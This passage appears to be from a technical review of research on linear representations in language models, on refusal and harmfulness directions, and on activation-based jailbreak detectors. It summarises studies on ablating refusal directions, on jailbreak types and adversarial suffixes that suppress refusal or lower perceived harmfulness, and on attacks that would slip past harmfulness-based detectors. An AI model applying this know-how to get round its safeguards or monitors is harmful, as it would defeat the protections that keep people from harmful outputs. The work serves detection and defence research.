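| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

The score can pick out Monday but gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. A second direction is necessary to tell them apart.

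A representation that uses two directions may encode two separate concepts instead of one two-dimensional concept. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be separate concepts that happen to appear together. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Real data meet this definition only approximately, so they measured the degree of irreducibility, and the circles scored highly.

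"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use a circular representation of the days of the week to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. It moved the day's activation to another position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation for the other day.

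Evidence that a model uses a representation does not establish how the model uses it. A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by going round the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114. The model probably uses the circle to identify the month named in the question, and a general addition mechanism to find the answer.

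*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether points between the days on the circle represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed Llama 3.1 8B's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.

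The days behave more like seven separate states than positions on a continuous circle, but parts of the linear picture still hold up well. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation usually stayed in line with one of them but moved 21–27% closer to the circle's centre, so its distance from the centre reflected confidence. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mostly shifted all seven days together, much as adding the same vector to each would.

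Engels and colleagues still call the circle linear in a broader sense, because it lies in a plane that a linear probe can find. The circle is a counterexample to the claim that each concept has one direction, but it is consistent with the idea that activations are sums of simple parts.

### One vector, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) more directly challenges two principles that Hewitt takes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. One is that a vector's length represents a concept's intensity, and the other is that adding vectors combines their concepts.

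In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector to steer a model towards four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. At one length, the vector makes the model answer with negative sentiment, which was one of the tasks, without steering it towards the other three. At another length, it steers the model towards one of those three instead. If length only controlled intensity, a longer vector would produce a stronger version of the same effect.

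Hewitt then trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task. Their sum steers towards an unrelated third task, although it should have combined the first two.

Both results are possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. If they were, adding αv would change the output scores by α times a fixed amount, so a longer vector would only enlarge the same change. Real layers contain units that respond only past a threshold. Suppose that, in a given direction, a vector longer than 2 activates a unit that produces gloomy text, and a vector longer than 5 also activates a unit that cancels the gloom and starts a different behaviour. The text would then be gloomy at length 3 but show the other behaviour at length 6. Because the vector has thousands of entries to adjust, gradient descent has many possible ways to reach one whose effect changes with length like this.

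Hewitt optimised these vectors to misbehave, so one objection is that they are unnatural and the results may not apply to vectors computed by averaging over real text. Hewitt sees no reason to call mean-difference or autoencoder vectors more natural. Trained vectors often steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and the average of many high-dimensional activations is an odd object too. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

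Part of such a definition seems available. A mean-difference vector connects two averages of activations from real text, and a strength between 0 and 1 moves one average part of the way to the other. Nothing ties a trained vector to activations that the model produces by itself. The mean-difference vector's link to real text doesn't fully answer Hewitt, since an average may not resemble any of the activations it was computed from. The gaps between the weekdays also show that points between two meaningful activations can lack a meaning of their own. The link is weaker at strengths well above 1 and when a researcher adds several vectors at once.

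Hewitt's experiments show that linearity doesn't hold in general, but they don't show that mean-difference vectors change meaning with length. An ordinary contrast is unlikely to accidentally produce a vector that does. In practice, a result at one steering strength is not evidence about another, and the sum of two vectors needs its own test. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity without checking.

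A projection score is the same simple calculation whatever the later layers do, so none of this stops a direction from separating attacks from harmless prompts. But it does undermine the assumption that a score twice as high means twice as much of the same thing.

Mean-difference vectors have problems too. Steering vectors often work on one prompt and fail on the next, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) argues that a single global direction should not behave this way. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B by breaking steering vectors down into the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. The entry for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. On its own, this result could mean either that the vectors do not encode their concepts or that the dictionary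 is a poor way to measure them.

### Saying and doing

A name such as "risk-taking" can cover two things that the model treats separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) steered four models while they either answered a questionnaire about their attitude to risk or performed a task that involved taking risks. The vector and its strength were the same in both settings.

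The effect depended on where the vector came from. Vectors from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed actual risk-taking in none of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons, usually by a wide margin, but their effect on the questionnaires stayed within the range of the random controls.

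Vectors built from direct instructions about the task seemed to affect both, though weakly. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that wording was responsible, so they removed twelve directions for surface cues, mostly words about quantity. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, while vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

Either kind of vector could pass a steering test and be labeled a "risk-taking direction", but the two were nearly perpendicular, and a researcher who tested only one setting would not discover the other vector. A similar mistake could occur in attack detection, where a vector built from descriptions of malicious users might detect talk about malice but miss malicious requests.

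The same experiments offer some support for combining vectors by addition. Adding a vector for self-report to one for behaviour moved reported and actual risk-taking in the same direction in 91% of cases. When Kocielnik and colleagues reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. These sums mostly had the same effects as their parts, unlike the sum that Hewitt trained. But this was a favourable case for addition, because the two vectors affected different outputs and were nearly perpendicular.

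### Models that can name the vector

Another way to test what a direction stands for is to add it to a model's activations and ask the model to name the concept. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a vector and to name its concept. Each vector was the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" minus the average activation for 152 neutral words. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others.

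| Model | Noticed the vector, before training | Noticed the vector, after training | Named the concept, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported a vector when there was none. Naming an unfamiliar concept is much harder than answering yes or no, so the vectors must carry specific information about their concepts. When the prompt suggested the wrong concept, Gemma 2 9B still named the right one 89% of the time. This fell to 70% with stronger hints in the system prompt.

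This is better evidence of meaning than a change in tone or sentiment, but the test would not reveal other concepts that the vector might carry. A vector that leads the model to output "London" could also carry "capital city" or "England". The models also rarely detected anything before training, so they had to learn to identify the concepts in the vectors. The fine-tuned model is in effect a very large probe, so its success shows that the information is available but not that the original model used it.

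The models also learned only a narrow skill. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean differences used in its training. It detected 91% of vectors made from the weights of a trained probe, whose average cosine similarity with the mean difference was 0.86, but 1% of first principal components, whose similarity was 0.29.

Noticing a vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded more often in all five after the training. The success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. This was partly because the trained models stayed coherent enough to give the intended wrong answer at steering strengths that made the original models produce nonsense.

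The training also damaged the models, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma 2 9B's score on school-level maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A method that taught models to detect vectors without this damage might give a different result. Still, the experiment shows that a model can report information about its activations even when that information doesn't protect its answers.

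Fonseca Rivera and Africa also traced how Gemma 2 9B produces its report. They added vectors at layer 28, and over the next 13 layers the resulting shifts turned towards a shared direction that signals that a vector has been added. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. Adding the transformed shift directly at layer 41 made a report as likely as normal steering did, but adding the original vector there did not, so the name "London vector" applies only at a particular layer.

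## What adversarial prompts do to harmfulness and refusal directions

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A contrast vector between the two kinds of request could therefore represent how harmful a request is, whether the model is about to refuse it, or a mixture of both. The difference matters for detecting jailbreaks because a successful jailbreak prevents the refusal, but the activations might still show that the request is harmful.

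### A direction that switches refusal on and off

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They made this comparison at every layer and at each chat-template token after the user's instruction, which gave them many candidate vectors per model. They then used separate validation instructions to choose the candidate that best caused refusal when they added it and best prevented refusal when they removed its direction, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

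They added the chosen vector to every token at its original layer to cause refusal, and removed the direction at every layer to prevent it. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, but with the direction removed, they mostly complied. In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the vector caused refusals. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous".

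This is strong causal evidence because the intervention could both induce and suppress refusal, and it worked on new requests and in free text, where adding the refusal vector from Panickssery and colleagues had no effect. But Arditi and colleagues selected their vectors for their effect on refusal, so their results show that each model has such a direction, not that any contrast between harmful and harmless requests will find it.

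The experiments also don't show what the direction represents. Gemma might have given its excuse about yoga because the vector made yoga look dangerous, or because the vector made the model start refusing and the model then gave a typical reason. We can't tell which from the examples used to make the vector, because the models refused nearly all harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what it does.

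### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models also refuse when they lack the information or ability to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, ambiguous, beyond the model's abilities or based on the assumption that the model is human. The last covers harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

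In Gemma, the vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Vectors for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to vectors for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each half. Adding any of the 11 vectors to Gemma raised refusals to at least 92% in both halves. The choice of vector mainly affected the wording. The vector for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it is an AI, while the vector for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

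They conclude that the vectors all act as a single control for refusal. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the vectors' effects can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything. In Qwen, the vector for incomplete requests also failed outright, leaving the refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

Removing directions revealed larger differences. The table shows the share of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing:

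| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A mixture can work better because averaging preserves what the vectors share and shrinks what is peculiar to each. If 11 unit-length vectors all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, their average has a cosine similarity with each of them of:

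√((1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11) ≈ 0.74

The low figures for general safety refusals are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing this direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. The mixture's success is the more reliable result. A sparse autoencoder analysis also supports a shared component. It found a small set of dictionary entries that were active across the categories, and a longer list specific to one or a few.

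A model can therefore have several refusal directions that share a large component, so a high refusal score in a detector doesn't necessarily indicate a dangerous request. The user might have forgotten to attach a document.

### Two early tests that seem to conflict

Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of that request. They ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful requests that it normally refused. They tested each request unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

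The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and for those with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests. A detector that flags high refusal scores would have caught the unchanged requests but missed the same requests with the adversarial suffix.

Arditi and colleagues traced part of the drop along the refusal direction to attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head draws information from earlier tokens according to its own weights. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they drew more on the suffix and contributed much less. The experiment covered only one suffix and one small model, so other attacks might work differently.

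Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that harmfulness could still be detected under attack. They made a direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in Vicuna 13B and tested it against a handwritten jailbreak and an adversarial suffix. The jailbreak got past the model's refusals about half the time, and the suffix usually did. The direction still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. They concluded that the model must be complying for some reason other than mistaking the requests for harmless ones.

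The two results would be compatible if Arditi's direction measured refusal and Zou's measured harmfulness. But both teams contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, so the directions' different names aren't enough to show that they measure different things.

### Comparing 25 kinds of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) point out that Zou and colleagues tested only two jailbreaks on one model. Ball and colleagues collected 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, style restrictions, distracting side tasks and adversarial suffixes, and applied them to 352 harmful requests. They used four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

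For each jailbreak type that worked well on a model, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average activation on jailbreak versions of the requests minus the average on the plain versions. They took the activations from a middle layer at the end of the instruction. Most pairs of jailbreak vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, even when the jailbreak texts had little in common.

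To find out whether the similarity mattered, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful attacks of each type and ran them again while subtracting a jailbreak vector at every token. They first gave all the vectors the same length. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over all the types:

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
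| Most effective jailbreak vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Least effective jailbreak vector | 13% | 14% | 0.4% | 11% |
| Random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped most attacks of other types. The vector from adversarial suffixes, which are usually unreadable, stopped every attack in the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it.

The random vector stopped 29–43% of attacks, sometimes by garbling the answer, so disruption alone can make a defence look partly effective. Subtracting a jailbreak vector usually produced a clear refusal, though it occasionally made the model repeat itself.

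With the jailbreak vectors added, the models gave harmful answers to 27–93% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and the vector, compared with 0–19% with a random vector. The jailbreak vectors therefore capture something that helps the attacks work.

#### Does perceived harmfulness fall?

A jailbreak might succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, Ball and colleagues made a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions. ChatGPT produced each harmless question by rewriting the harmful one, keeping most of its words and sentence structure. They then measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations at the end of successful jailbreak prompts.

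For most models, the similarity was clearly lower than for plain harmful requests. It fell most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. Zou and colleagues also used Vicuna 13B, so a difference between model families can't explain why the two studies seem to disagree.

However, the size of the reduction did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. The largest reductions came from two types that place the request among innocent writing tasks. One, which asks for several poems and a piece of prose, succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while the most successful role-play succeeded on 97%. Another role-play succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen despite a fairly small reduction. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes represent a request as harmful but follow the instruction anyway.

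The measurements cover only successful attempts, so they don't show whether failed attempts reduce the similarity just as much. If failed attempts do, the reduction may come from the extra text and have little to do with why the attack succeeds.

#### What else the jailbreak vectors share

The conference version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) adds another jailbreak type and three Llama models that resist most of the attacks. Subtracting jailbreak vectors also prevented attacks that otherwise succeeded on these models.

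In the original four models, the average similarity between jailbreak vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. In every model except MPT 7B, the vectors pointed partly against the harmfulness vector. They must share something besides lower harmfulness, because removing the harmfulness direction from them made them only slightly less similar to each other.

Ball and colleagues checked that the similarity wasn't just a general property of the models' activations. A vector for happiness was much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, and so was one for translating requests into Italian, which failed as a jailbreak. But these controls don't rule out an effect of prompt length because, unlike translation, most jailbreaks add a lot of text. Wrapping harmless requests in the same templates would be a better test.

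### An attack that passes as harmless

A simplified example shows how an attack could lower the harmfulness score and also move the activation somewhere unusual. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (4, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), as in the earlier worked example, so the projection score is again the first entry. A detector with its threshold halfway between the two averages flags any score above 2.5.

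If a mild attack moves a harmful request from (4, 2) to (3, 5), its score falls from 4 to 3, but the detector still flags it. Perceived harmfulness can therefore fall, as Ball and colleagues found, and still be detectable, as Zou and colleagues found.

A stronger attack moves the request to (1.5, 6). The score is now 1.5, so the request passes as harmless. But its distance from the centre of the harmless requests is:

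√((1.5 − 1)² + (6 − 2)²) ≈ 4.03

This is more than the distance of 3 between the harmful and harmless centres. The attack looks harmless only because the projection score doesn't include the second entry, where the attack is far from both groups.

The strong attack's jailbreak vector is the shift from the plain request:

(1.5, 6) − (4, 2) = (−2.5, 4)

The stronger attack's vector has a cosine similarity of −0.53 with the harmfulness direction, so it points partly against it. The mild attack's vector is (−1, 3). Removing the harmfulness direction from the two vectors leaves (0, 4) and (0, 3), which point the same way. This matches the finding that jailbreak vectors stay similar after the same operation.

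The example also shows how one attack's vector can stop another attack. Subtracting the strong attack's vector from the mild attack gives:

(3, 5) − (−2.5, 4) = (5.5, 1)

The result is well on the harmful side of the threshold, although the vector came from a different attack.

The second axis can reveal the attack only if ordinary harmless prompts don't also lie far out on it. For example, if the axis mostly reflects role-play, a request for a children's play might be at (1, 6), close to the attack. Real activations also have thousands of entries, and a researcher can't know in advance which ones a new attack will change.

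### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harmfulness from refusal, which earlier contrasts had combined. They noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the prompt omits the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. This suggested that the decision to refuse may form at those tokens, after the model has processed the request.

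They therefore compared two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. They first located the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. Then they looked at the model's mistakes, which are the cases where harmfulness and refusal come apart:

| Request | Closest group at the end of the instruction | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
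|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Harmful | Answered |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Harmless | Refused |

Activations at the instruction's last token grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Among nearby positions, only the instruction's last token showed the harmfulness pattern in all the models.

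The grouping alone doesn't prove that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. The model might misclassify how harmful some requests are, as the team notes in a blog post also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The activations at the end of the prompt could then still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly for those requests. The team used steering to test this.

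#### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction and a refusal vector at the end of the prompt. Adding either vector made models refuse harmless requests, so this test did not distinguish them. But in Llama 2, the vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to the team's conference slides.

They then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

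The result for the harmfulness vector is convincing, because a push towards refusal alone would not make a model answer "Certainly". The result for the refusal vector is harder to interpret, because "No" means that the request is harmless but is also a natural way to refuse. The vector might make a request seem more harmful and still produce "No" by promoting words of refusal. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would have avoided this problem.

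In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader raised a related objection that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The team agreed that the refusal vector may work more shallowly, by making the model produce refusal words. They added that if the model didn't have to choose from fixed answers, steering might sometimes make it decline to answer at all.

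#### How far this reconciles the earlier results

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts scored low overall on their refusal measure, but some types still scored high on their harmfulness measure. This supports the idea that Arditi and colleagues saw an attack suppress refusal while Zou and colleagues measured harmfulness.

The same distinction suggests that some of the fall in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues found may have been a fall in refusal. They took their main harmfulness vector from the tag that ends the instruction, which is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. They confirmed that adding the vector makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal vector would have the same effect. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the reductions were smaller in three of the four models, which fits this explanation.

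The harmfulness direction also seems less tied to the model's behaviour than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how its activations represented harmfulness. This makes the harmfulness direction a promising basis for a detector.

The harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, such as different kinds of crime or abuse, while the refusal direction varied less. A harmfulness vector made from one category may therefore work less well on another. Joad and colleagues found a variety of refusal directions, but their categories went well beyond safety, so the two findings are compatible.

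### Some attacks hide the harm as well

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the two token positions to compare three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. They made each vector from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured successful attacks at layer 27 of 32. They also made separate harmfulness and refusal vectors from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies.

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both measures during the reply |
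|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording the request | Low | High | High |
| Disguising the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the account from Zhao and colleagues, since it suppressed refusal and left harmfulness high. The other two attacks don't fit because they lowered harmfulness at the end of the instruction, so a detector that read only the harmfulness direction would probably miss them. The code attack's activations were close to those of harmless prompts on both measures.

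The rewording attack succeeded even though the refusal measure was high, which is puzzling if the refusal direction controls refusal. One possible explanation is that layer 27 comes too late for a high score to have much influence on what the model does. Chua and colleagues report the same pattern at the other layers where the directions are distinct, but most of those are also late. The result suggests that a refusal score is not a reliable measure of whether a model will refuse.

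The choice of layer could also explain why studies disagree about whether harmfulness and refusal are separate directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between the two directions was highest around layer 12 and much lower from layers 20 to 28. A study of only the middle layers could therefore find what looks like a single direction, while a study of later layers could find two.

#### Harmfulness returns in the reply

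In all three attacks, the harmfulness measure was higher during the reply than for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harmful content as it writes it. The measure may instead respond to the harmful words already in the reply. They made the vector by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it would pick up differences in subject matter even if the model made no judgement. Either way, checking the reply may detect an attack that checking the prompt misses, although by then the model has begun to answer.

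Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful prompts, so that an attack would have to suppress both. After training, the persona and rewording attacks moved into the region of ordinary harmful requests, and the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B. These results are consistent with the idea that the gap between the directions helps attacks succeed, but the training also directly taught the models to refuse harmful prompts, which could also explain the drop.

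### Reproducing a steering vector with text

Attackers can usually change only the text of a prompt, so we can learn little about them from steering if it creates activations that no prompt could produce. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) tested whether adding text to a prompt could reproduce the effect of a steering vector.

The first vector made models answer English questions in German. Adding it to Gemma 2 2B at the template tokens worked on 27 of 30 questions, and text chosen to match its effect on the activations worked on 26. In Qwen3 1.7B, the text worked on 29 of 30. Each question had its own text in these tests, but a single text also worked on 73% of 30 new questions in Gemma and 97% in Llama 3.2 3B.

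German is an easy case, since simply asking for an answer in German would normally do the same thing. Text was less successful at reproducing a vector that reduces refusal. Akar tested this on 22 harmful requests to Gemma and scored the answers in two ways:

| Method | No refusal phrase in the answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 82% | 50% |
| Text | 91% | 27% |

The text was slightly better than the vector at avoiding refusal phrases, but only about half as good at producing harmful answers. The gap between the columns shows that counting refusal phrases is a poor measure of jailbreak success, because a model can avoid them and still give a useless or harmless answer.

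The thesis shows more convincingly that prompts can reproduce a steered model's outputs than that they reproduce its internal states, because text and a vector can produce the same behaviour through different activations. But it does show that someone who controls only the prompt, possibly an adaptive attacker, can produce some of the effects of steering.

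## Turning a direction into a detector

To use a direction as a detector, a researcher computes each prompt's projection score and flags the prompt if the score passes a threshold. This costs very little, because the model computes the activations anyway when it reads the prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what to flag, and collect examples with and without it.
2. Choose the layer and token where a direction best separates examples that played no part in computing it.
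3. Compute each prompt's projection score at that layer and token.
4. Set the threshold on harmless prompts, for example at the score that only 1% of them exceed.
5. Freeze these choices, then report recall on new attacks and the false positive rate on new harmless prompts.

### What to flag

A detector can look for a harmful request, a refusal the model is about to make, or signs of the attack itself. Each kind of detector needs different examples and misses different cases.

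| Target | Examples with it | Examples without it | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests on similar subjects | Attacks that make the request look harmless, and injections with a harmless instruction |
| Coming refusal | Requests the model refuses | Requests it answers | Jailbreaks that suppress refusal |
| Attack | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts, including long ones and role-play | Unfamiliar kinds of attack |

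A refusal detector scores highest on plain harmful requests, which the model would have refused anyway. The most important prompts to catch are successful jailbreaks, but many of these suppress refusal. The detector can still catch them if the refusal score falls only partway, or only in some layers.

An attack detector has to tell attacks apart from harmless traffic, but a jailbreak vector contrasts jailbreaks with plain harmful requests. In the earlier two-entry example, harmless requests were at (1, 2), plain harmful ones at (4, 2), a strong attack at (1.5, 6) and a mild attack at (3, 5). The mild attack scores only 1.5 above the harmless average along the strong attack's jailbreak vector, compared with 3.2 above it along the difference between the strong attack and the harmless average. The jailbreak vector does worse because it points partly against harmfulness, which lowers the score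 of a request that still looks harmful.

Where to read the activation also depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is encoded at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. A model with 32 layers and five candidate tokens gives 160 combinations, so the chosen detector has to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose the layer and token.

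A detector can also score every token, which helps it catch a short attack in a long document. It then needs a rule for combining the scores, and Wu and colleagues mention both the highest score and the average. Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, a harmless 100-token prompt would have about a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, and a 1,000-token prompt about a 63% chance.

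### Setting the threshold

A threshold halfway between the two averages is rarely the right one. Suppose harmless requests have an average score of 1 and harmful ones 4, as in the earlier example, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The halfway threshold, 2.5, flags 93% of harmful requests but also 7% of harmless ones. Flagging only 1% of harmless requests requires a threshold of 3.33, which lowers recall to 75%. The detector would then miss the mild attack, which scored 3 along this direction.

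The number of harmless prompts limits how precisely a researcher can set the threshold. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 200 harmless prompts to set several detectors to a false positive rate of 5%. About ten of those prompts score above such a threshold, so the true rate could easily be between 2.5% and 8%. With 10,000 prompts, about 100 would score above a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and the true rate would probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

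The harmless prompts should also include some that merely sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A threshold based only on requests for recipes and summaries would make the detector look better than it is.

### HiddenDetect

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple refusal detector for chat models that accept images as well as text. It compares the model's activations with a refusal vector. This vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, 1 if the token is on a list of refusal words and 0 otherwise, so it isn't a contrast vector.

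The detector takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and multiplies it by the matrix that normally produces next-token scores. It then computes the cosine similarity between these scores and the refusal vector. A high similarity means the layer's activation already favours the words on the list.

This is close to a projection score. If h is the activation, W is the matrix and r is the refusal vector, then:

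(Wh) · r = h · (Wᵀr)

The vector Wᵀr is the sum of the output vectors for the listed words, so apart from the rescaling in cosine similarity, the detector measures the activation along one fixed direction.

Jiang and colleagues built the list from words in the models' refusals and from the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. Some of the 20 entries in the published version express regret, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but others, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "harmful", describe the danger. The detector therefore measures a mixture of refusal and harmfulness, despite the vector's name.

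The detector uses a range of layers chosen by comparing six unsafe prompts with six safe ones. The gap at each layer is the difference between the two groups' average similarities. The range runs from the first to the last layer where this gap is larger than at the model's final layer. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, these are layers 16 to 29. The detector computes the area under the similarity curve across the range and flags a prompt if the result passes a threshold.

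The table shows the AUROC for three models:

| Test | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe text questions | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| Text jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| Mixed image and text attacks | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| Requests written inside images | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| Average | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |

The best competing method in the main comparison averaged 0.798 on LLaVA. The choice of layers mattered a lot, especially for requests written inside images. In a separate comparison, the AUROC on these requests was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the remaining layers.

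The layer results help explain how a refusal detector can catch jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and made it peak later. In LLaVA, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, but at the last layer many malicious prompts scored lower than harmless ones, so a detector that read only that layer would have missed them.

The near-perfect score on mixed attacks deserves some suspicion. The safe examples came from a general test of image understanding and the unsafe ones from a collection of attacks, so the two sets differ in style as well as in harm. Several of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers had requests written inside images, a format that also appears in the tests. The results also leave out recall at a fixed false positive rate, so we can't tell how many attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable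 number of false alarms.

### The best direction for detection

A contrast vector depends only on the averages of the two groups, but how well it works as a detector also depends on how widely the scores spread around those averages.

Let δ be the contrast vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, and assume that Σ is the same for both groups. For any direction w, the average scores of the two groups differ by w · δ, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The separation, in standard deviations, is:

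D(w) = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

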